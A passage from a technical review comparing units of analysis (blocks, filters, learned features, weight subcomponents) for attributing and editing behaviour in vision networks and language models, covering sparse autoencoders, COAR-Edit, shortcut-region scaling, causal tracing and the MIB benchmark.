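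Kim, Han and Kwak propose the pointwise feature vector as an alternative unit. It contains the values of all channels at one position in the feature map, or a whole token in a Vision Transformer, together with the pixels that produced them. It keeps the overlapping directions intact and needs no extra training. But it can still contain several features, so an analyst has to decompose it to name each one.

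### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find such directions. It represents a vector $x$ from the original network as a combination of a few features taken from a large collection. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), used a version with the formula

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

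The first equation calculates how active each feature is and keeps only the $k$ highest values. The second rebuilds the vector from those features, where each feature's direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts the weights to make the error $x-\hat{x}$ small.

Kim and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised Vision Transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. They labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer, which implies eleven layers per model rather than the usual twelve. Early features mostly responded to colours, lines and positions, and later ones to objects or their parts, such as the foreheads of various animals. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people without experience in the field found features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret.

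Labels based on the patches where a feature is most active can be unreliable. Kim, Han and Kwak point out that attention mixes information from distant parts of an image, so a feature can be active at patches far from whatever triggered it. They trace each activation back to the input pixels before labelling the feature. Kim and colleagues looked at whole images, the most active patches and the classes in which a feature was most active, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

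### The residual replacement model

To explain a prediction, Kim and colleagues connect the features of successive layers in what they call a residual replacement model. They estimate the importance of a connection from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where $m$ is the logit of the target class minus the average logit, and $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. The product estimates how much of the output depends on $u$ by way of $d$. Starting in the last layer, they select the $k$ features that matter most for the class. In the layer before, they select the $k$ features with the strongest connections to those already chosen, and so on back to the first layer. The selected features and connections form a circuit.

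For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features up to layer 5 responded to green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6 and became features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature that responded only to Granny Smith apples appeared in layer 9. Block scores could show that layers 6 and 9 matter for this image, but not that layer 6 adds roundness and layer 9 combines it with colour.

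Kim and colleagues tested whether such circuits account for the model's output by keeping only the selected features and setting the others to their medians. Faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(G)-m(\emptyset)}$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with nothing selected. The table gives faithfulness in % for 1,500 images, summarised over circuits of different sizes.

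| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Features did much better than neurons, but the choice of unit may not be the only reason. The selection relies on gradients, which are noisy in Vision Transformers. Correcting the gradients raised the score of the supervised model's neuron circuits from 26.3% to 61.4%. In CLIP, the selected neurons did little better than random ones even after the correction, so the method may have failed to find the important neurons. The feature graph also has an extra node in each layer for the autoencoder's error, which covers everything the features miss. A circuit that contains this node keeps more of the original computation than one would expect from its few nodes.

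A second test, which removes the circuit and measures how much of the output disappears, hardly distinguishes features from neurons. Selected features scored at least 99.6% and selected neurons at least 94.2%, but random neurons also scored at least 81%.

The debiasing test is more practical. Many ImageNet photographs of freight cars show graffiti, so a model can learn to treat graffiti as evidence for "freight car". For each of seven classes known to have this kind of problem, Kim and colleagues built the circuit for one image, found the misleading feature and ablated it. They then measured how well the model could distinguish images showing only the misleading cue from images of the real object. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917, so ablating one feature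 found from one image gave about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. The main comparison doesn't include ablating another feature from the same layer, but general damage to the model would be unlikely to improve the AUC.

These features describe the state of the stream between layers, so they don't replace scores for the layers themselves. A strong connection between a feature in layer 9 and a similar one in layer 10 may only mean that the skip connection carried the feature past layer 10 unchanged. Kim and colleagues found many such pairs and acknowledge that their method does not explain what the attention steps and MLPs do. To find which layer introduced the graffiti feature, an analyst would still have to ablate layers and see when the feature disappears.

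### Decomposing the weights

Sparse autoencoders decompose a network's activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose its weights instead, and do not assume that neurons or heads are the right units. The method writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

where each $U_cV_c^{\top}$ is a subcomponent that detects one direction in the matrix's input and responds by writing one direction to its output. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

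Training aims to minimize the number of subcomponents needed for each input. The rest must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without much change to the output. This requirement prevents the method from treating both subcomponents in a pair as unnecessary when they cancel out or can replace each other, which ordinary ablation can do. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training uses random ones and some chosen to change the output as much as possible.

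Braun and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with four layers and six attention heads per layer. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever important, and 205 were needed for a typical token. Most of the subcomponents in the attention matrices they examined had weights in all six heads. Some of these combined across heads to perform recognisable tasks, such as attending to the previous token, so a score for one head would capture only part of such a task.

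Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, so it can span several attention heads but not several layers. Grouping subcomponents into larger components could remove this limit, but Braun and colleagues rarely used their grouping method because the subcomponents were usually interpretable already.

The decomposed model also predicts less well than the original. With only the important subcomponents active, its prediction loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original had reached after 8% to 12% of its training, before finishing at 2.71. An optimiser searching for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents changed the output moderately after 20 steps and drastically after 160, so some of those subcomponents must still matter when others are missing. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not be desirable, but they do not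 claim to know how much a correct decomposition should have. These results come from one language model, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a Vision Transformer.

### Objections to learned units

Learned features depend on how an extra model is trained. Researchers have to choose how many features an autoencoder has and how many can be active at once, and Kim and colleagues found no agreed values for Vision Transformers. They tried a range of settings and kept autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part can contain information the network needs. In one of their circuits, for a feature that detects the left side of objects, the important inputs included an error node, which represents this unexplained part. Deleting a residual block has its own problems, but the remaining parts all come from the original network.

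A larger autoencoder may also replace a broad feature such as "dog" with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Braun and colleagues tested transcoders, a related method that uses learned features to imitate an MLP. When they increased the number of available features from about 4,000 to 32,000, the transcoders used more of them, which they attribute to splitting in an appendix. By contrast, the number of weight subcomponents in use stayed about the same when the number available grew eightfold. Splitting matters for attribution because a score of 4 for one broad feature might become four scores of 1, and a ranking by score would then be quite different.

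Learned features are not a unique decomposition, but Melander and colleagues found that changing the random seed of their autoencoder for ResNet-50 hardly changed the results. This gives only some reassurance, because they added together all the modes related to a class before comparing two runs. The total pattern for "black widow" can be stable even if each run splits it into modes differently. A larger autoencoder also found more modes for a class, but their total was no more closely related to the class, which suggests that some of the modes were redundant.

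Anyone who attributes an error to a learned feature should train a second autoencoder with another seed and a third with a different number of features. If both contain a feature that points in nearly the same direction and has a similar effect when ablated, the attribution probably reflects the network. If one autoencoder splits the effect among several features, the analyst can score the group as a single component.

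## How the choice of unit affects editing, and how to choose it

An analyst who has found the components behind an error may want to repair the network by switching them off. Most components also do other things, so switching them off removes those functions too. If the units are too large, the error may disappear, but accuracy falls on unrelated images.

### Edits based on filter scores

Shah and colleagues tested whether COAR's scores, which they fit to random ablations, can guide such repairs. Their procedure, COAR-Edit, needs a few target images, on which the predictions should change, and a few reference images, on which they should stay the same. For each component $i$ it calculates

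$$\tau_i=\frac{\mu_i(T)-\mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T|+\sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}$$

where $\mu_i(T)$ and $\sigma_i^2(T)$ are the mean and variance of the component's scores over the target images $T$, and $R$ stands for the reference images. This is the statistic of an ordinary two-sample t-test. To raise the margin on the target images, the analyst ablates the $k$ components with the most negative values. To lower it, the analyst ablates the $k$ with the most positive values. The analyst chooses $k$, for example by cross-validation.

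An edit can do harm even when $\tau_i$ is strongly negative. Removing a filter that averages −4 on the target images and 0 on the reference images raises the target margins by 4 on average and leaves the average reference margin unchanged. A filter that averages 0 on the target images and 4 on the reference images has the same difference, but removing it lowers the reference margins without improving the target margins on average. The analyst therefore has to check the edited network on other images, as Shah and colleagues did.

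| Purpose of the edit | Network | Components ablated | Accuracy on target images | Effect on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 8 (0.04%) | 66% → 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst group in Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 210 (0.9%) | 64% → 83% | Average accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst group in CelebA | ResNet-50 | 26 (0.1%) | 47% → 85% | Test accuracy 5% lower |
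| Disable a planted trigger | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 25 (1%) | 37% → 84% | Within 1% on images without the trigger |
| Resist misleading text | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 (0.4%) | 51% → 89% | Accuracy on images without text preserved |

The trigger was a blue square the researchers had added to half of the airplane images in the training set. Adding the square to test images lowered the network's accuracy from 89% to 37%. In the last row, words such as "taxi" on pictures of household objects misled CLIP. Shah and colleagues chose the 300 components using 15 pairs of images with and without artificially added text, and the edit also raised accuracy on photographs of real written text from 54% to 86%. The "chain-link fence" edit also worked on sketches. These results are good evidence that the edits didn't just fit the images used to choose them.

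The two worst-group results start from the same accuracies as the fine-tuning experiments of You and colleagues, whose best results were 80.9% on Waterbirds and 57.8% on CelebA. Switching off 26 filters did far better on CelebA, though it lowered overall accuracy somewhat.

Shah and colleagues also made a separate edit for every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 misclassified. Each edit corrected the prediction for its image, with a median loss of accuracy of at most 0.2%. The validation set has 50,000 images, so a typical edit could lose up to 100 correct predictions to gain one. Such edits are therefore more useful for checking the attribution scores than for repairing the model.

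Deleting a block could not be as selective as these edits. The smallest blocks in ResNet-50 have 384 filters, nearly twice as many as the largest ResNet-50 edit in the table ablates. One encoder layer of ViT-B/16 has 6,912 weight-matrix rows, 23 times as many as the CLIP edit ablates. Shah and colleagues consider even filter ablation a blunt tool, and suggest combining their scores with gradient-based editing for finer changes.

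### Changing several stages at once

An edit can also cover a large part of the network and still be selective if it affects only certain image regions. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Both were trained on five datasets in which the label was strongly correlated with another attribute. In the paper's version of CelebA, for instance, 90% of the blond people were women and 90% of the others were men.

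To find the misleading regions, they compared the biased classifier with two helper models, one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to predict the other attribute. They treated a region as a shortcut if the biased classifier ranked it similarly to the attribute model, after allowing for the balanced model. Swapping the roles of the two helpers gave the regions relevant to the task. They then multiplied the network's features at each position $i$ by

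$$\gamma_i=(1-s_i)(1+t_i)$$

where $s_i$ and $t_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how strongly the position belongs to the shortcut and to the task. Every channel at a position gets the same factor, so the experiment compares depths in the network, not individual components.

The outcome measure was the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups. The table shows how much the edit reduced this gap, in percentage points, averaged over the five datasets. Achara and colleagues used both maps made for each image and maps averaged over groups of images with similar patterns.

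| Network | Part changed | Reduction with group maps | Reduction with image maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Last stage | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Last two stages | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Last three stages | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-50 | All stages | −11.9 | −7.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Last layer | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Last three layers | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Last six layers | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | All twelve layers | 7.4 | 4.4 |

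Averaged over both kinds of map, changing the last two stages worked best for ResNet-50, reducing the gap by 3.15 points. The original gap was about 32 points, and training on balanced data reduced it to about 12, so the edit achieved only a small part of the reduction that balanced data did. For the Vision Transformer, changing every layer worked best, reducing the gap by an average of 5.9 points.

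The evidence for choosing two stages is weak. Changing the last three stages worked better with image maps and was only half a point worse overall. Results also varied widely between datasets. With two stages changed, the effect on ResNet-50 ranged from a reduction of 7.7 points on CelebA to an increase of 0.5 on ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion images. On chest X-rays the reduction was 0.1 points with group maps and 5.2 with image maps. The Vision Transformer's results were all positive but ranged from 1.8 to 12.8 points. Achara and colleagues also appear to have picked the best depth using the same results they report as the edit's performance, which would make the edit look somewhat better than it is.

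Changing all the stages of ResNet-50 may have done harm because the edits compound. If each stage multiplies the signal at a position by 0.5, two stages reduce it to roughly a quarter and four stages to roughly a sixteenth. The experiment therefore varies the edit's strength together with its depth. Changing one stage at a time, with the same total factor, would separate the two.

For the Vision Transformer, which part of a layer was scaled mattered more than the layer's depth. The figures in the table come from scaling only the value vectors, which carry the information that attention passes between tokens. With group maps, this reduced the gap by 7.4 points. Scaling the queries and keys, which determine where each token attends, widened it by 6.6 points, and scaling the MLPs made almost no difference. Scaling all of these together widened it by 19.9 points. An analyst who treated the encoder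 layer as a single unit would have seen only this large increase and missed the improvement from scaling the value vectors alone.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers have asked whether the layer that matters most for a language model's behaviour is also the best place to edit that behaviour. A common way to find this layer is causal tracing. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicts the right answer, then restores one layer's original state and measures how much the answer's probability recovers.

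In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues compared the results of causal tracing with the success of edits at different layers. For a given fact, the tracing results barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit. The layer's position alone was a much better predictor.

Later evidence is mixed. Shah and colleagues call the question contested, and cite work by Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues in which some localisation methods found the right place in controlled settings. In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues reported that edits to the components that look up a fact were more robust than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch questioned whether a successful edit shows that its location was correct. They found a case where optimised edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model.

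These findings are compatible with COAR's success because COAR-Edit works by switching off filters, and its scores predict the effect of doing so. Editing a fact, however, means writing in a new answer. If layer 6 retrieves the old answer, an edit in layer 10 can overwrite it just as well, even though tracing would identify layer 6. A block's ablation score is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of deleting or weakening the block, but a poor guide to whether retraining it would fix an error.

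### Are whole layers too coarse?

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024; new version in *Computational Linguistics*, March 2026), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues survey the units that researchers use to explain networks causally. In the 2024 version, they argue that full layers have "little explanatory power" and serve best as starting points for finer investigations. A layer holds many features and plays many roles, so researchers can know that it matters without knowing what it does. Intervening on a whole layer also tends to cause side effects.

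The survey recognises that layers have the advantage of being few, so even slow methods can cover them all. It also ties the choice of unit to the purpose of the study. Researchers who want to explain a behaviour without a prior hypothesis should start with fine units such as learned features. Those who already have a hypothesis about how the network works can search for the subspaces that match its steps. Those who only want to know where something happens may find individual neurons or full layers enough.

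Coarse units are enough to answer many useful questions. Dankers and Titov asked whether language models memorise wrong labels in early or late layers, and answered this by swapping layers, without identifying a single neuron. Coarse units also make it practical to compare stages of training. An analyst can measure ResNet-50's sixteen block scores at 50 checkpoints with 850 runs per image, whereas measuring every filter would take more than a million. Comparisons between architectures almost require coarse units, because a filter in a ResNet has no counterpart in a Vision Transformer, but one can still ask whether each network depends more on its first or its second half.

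Mueller and colleagues are right about explanation, since a list of sixteen numbers doesn't show how a network recognises a pen. But the same objection applies, to a lesser extent, to a list of filter scores. In their survey, they cite work by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which ablating learned features was more effective than ablating neurons, and also say there is little evidence on which units work best for which applications. The case against layers is therefore strong for explanation and fine editing but weak for comparing depths.

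### Searching from coarse to fine

If layers are starting points, the natural procedure is to score the large units first and look inside only the important ones. For one misclassified image and ResNet-50, it would go as follows:

1. Run the intact network, then delete each of the sixteen blocks in turn. This takes 17 runs.
2. Rank the blocks by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and choose one or more to open.
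3. Ablate the filters in each chosen block one at a time. For a block in the last stage, this takes 3,072 runs.
4. Ablate the filters with the most negative scores together to measure their joint effect.
5. Check the edited network on other images.

If the analyst ablates individual filters only in block 14, the analysis takes 3,089 runs before the final checks, about 14% of the 22,721 needed to ablate every filter in the network. After choosing an encoder layer in a Vision Transformer, the analyst can score the layer's twelve heads and its MLP as a whole with 13 more runs, then score the MLP's 3,072 hidden units only if the MLP matters.

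The saving depends on opening the right blocks, but the search never opens a block whose parts cancel out. Suppose block 6 contains one filter that adds 5 to the margin and another that subtracts 5, while block 11 contains a single filter that subtracts 1. Block 6 scores 0 and block 11 scores −1, so the search opens block 11 and finds a repair that raises the margin by 1, but misses the one in block 6 that would raise it by 5.

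Random partial ablations can expose such a block. The analyst switches off each filter in the block's last convolution with probability one half, records the change in the margin, and repeats this with new random choices. If the filters' effects $s_j$ add up, then the variance of the change is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_j s_j^2$$

Squaring removes the signs, so opposite effects no longer cancel. The variance is 12.5 for block 6 and 0.25 for block 11. Twenty random choices for each of the sixteen blocks take 320 runs, which adds little to the search. The analyst should use only the last convolution, whose filters work in parallel. A large variance can also come from many small effects, so it is a reason to examine the filters inside a block but doesn't prove that a few of them are strong.

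The search can miss two other patterns. Dormant backups show up only when the analyst deletes blocks in pairs, and ResNet-50 has 120 pairs. The relevant filters may also be spread thinly over many blocks, as in the example of 30 channels in nine blocks, and then no single block might stand out. When the search finds no good repair, the analyst has to score all the filters, as COAR does.

### A test for choosing the unit

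Analysts can choose a unit by testing which unit's scores better predict the effects of ablations that were not used to calculate those scores. Shah and colleagues used this kind of test to compare estimators, and it works equally well for comparing units. It is a fairer basis for choosing than the existence of a ranking, since any unit will produce one.

Both sets of scores must predict the effects of the same ablations. A redundant pair of neurons shows how much the choice of ablations matters. Each neuron scores 0, and their block scores 1. Suppose the analyst predicts the effect of removing one neuron by dividing the block's score equally between the two, which gives 0.5.

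| What is removed | Actual fall in output | Prediction from the block score | Prediction from the neuron scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both neurons | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron scores correctly predict the effect of the small ablation and the block score that of the large one, so the analyst should test scores on the kind of ablation that matters for the purpose. If the purpose is to find which blocks a compressed network can do without, the test should delete pairs and triples of whole blocks. If it is to repair an error with as little damage as possible, the test should remove small sets of filters.

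A full comparison would have four steps:

1. Choose a set of test ablations and measure the margin after each, on images that played no part in the choice of units.
2. Estimate block scores and filter scores from other ablations, with the same number of runs for each.
3. Predict the test margins from both. Compare the squared errors as well as the correlations.
4. Repeat the comparison on other images and on networks trained from other random seeds.

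The last step needs some care because filter 17 in one network has no counterpart in another. The analyst can still check whether filter scores predict better than block scores in every network, and whether the filters selected by the same procedure have a similar effect each time. Achara and colleagues found only this second kind of stability when they used their maps to flag the 20% of images most likely to be misclassified by each of several independently trained models. Two models shared between 26% and 53% of the flagged images, depending on the dataset and architecture, where chance would give 20%. But the flagged images always contained more than their share of the errors, on average between 31.5% and 73.8%.

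The analyst also needs random groups for comparison. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that a metric can seem to confirm structure that is no better than a random baseline. For a set of filters chosen to repair an error, the control is many random sets of the same size from the same layers, as it was for the Waterbirds channels. For blocks, the analyst can assign the filters to sixteen random groups of the same sizes as the blocks, estimate a score for each group, and use these scores to predict the effects of small filter ablations. If they predict these effects as well as the block scores do, the block boundaries do not improve the predictions. Melander and colleagues used random groups in a similar way to test attention heads.

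The analyst should keep blocks as the unit unless the finer scores predict better by more than the results vary between seeds. Blocks take less compute, and their scores are easier to compare between networks. Editing is an exception, because a repair that needs 26 filters can't use a whole block, however well the block's score predicts.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish evidence that an intervention changes behaviour under the tested conditions from evidence that it has found the one mechanism responsible. An accurate block score is only the first kind of evidence. Other groupings of the same filters might pass the test just as well.

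### Benchmarks and valid groupings

Studies rarely compare units of different kinds on the same task. Aaron Mueller and colleagues criticised this in 2024, and in 2025 he and a larger group released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which allows such comparisons for language models. MIB has two parts and covers four tasks and five models.

The first part tests how well methods find the components and connections that a task depends on. It measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when only those the method selects are kept, for selections of different sizes. Methods that estimate each component's effect and methods that learn which components to keep did best.

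In the second part of MIB, methods have to find where a model stores an intermediate quantity, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They can use individual neurons or directions in a layer's activations. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from labelled examples, performed best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. More elaborate units therefore aren't necessarily better. But MIB doesn't show whether blocks or filters are the better unit, because its second part compares ways of dividing up a layer's activations, and all its models process text.

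The second part of MIB builds on causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed for neural networks. It gives a strict condition for when a simple description of a network is valid. Let $N$ be the network, $M$ the simpler description, and $A$ a rule that translates states and interventions from the network to the description. For every intervention $x$ that the description covers, it must be true that

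$$A(N \text{ after } x) = M \text{ after } A(x)$$

Intervening on the network and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then intervening on the summary. Researchers often test this by running the network on two inputs, copying the values of one group of neurons from the first run into the second, and checking whether the output changes as the simpler description predicts.

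When neurons are grouped into blocks, the condition requires a block's summary to keep everything that later blocks use. Suppose a block's update has two coordinates, and the classifier uses only the first. The updates (2, 0) and (2, 3) then have the same direct effect on the margin. But if a later block responds to the second coordinate, the two updates lead to different outputs. A summary that records only the direct effect can't distinguish them, so it fails the condition, even though the grouping itself may be sound. Recording the whole update would satisfy the condition but simplify much less.

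A list of ablation scores is also a description in this sense. The condition would require every margin the list predicts to be exact, which interactions between blocks make impossible in practice. The error on held-out ablations measures how far the list is from meeting the condition. The condition alone can't determine the best resolution, because a description that keeps every neuron separate and copies the network exactly always meets it. An analyst who wants a simpler account has to decide how much error is acceptable for their question and use the coarsest units that keep the error within that limit.
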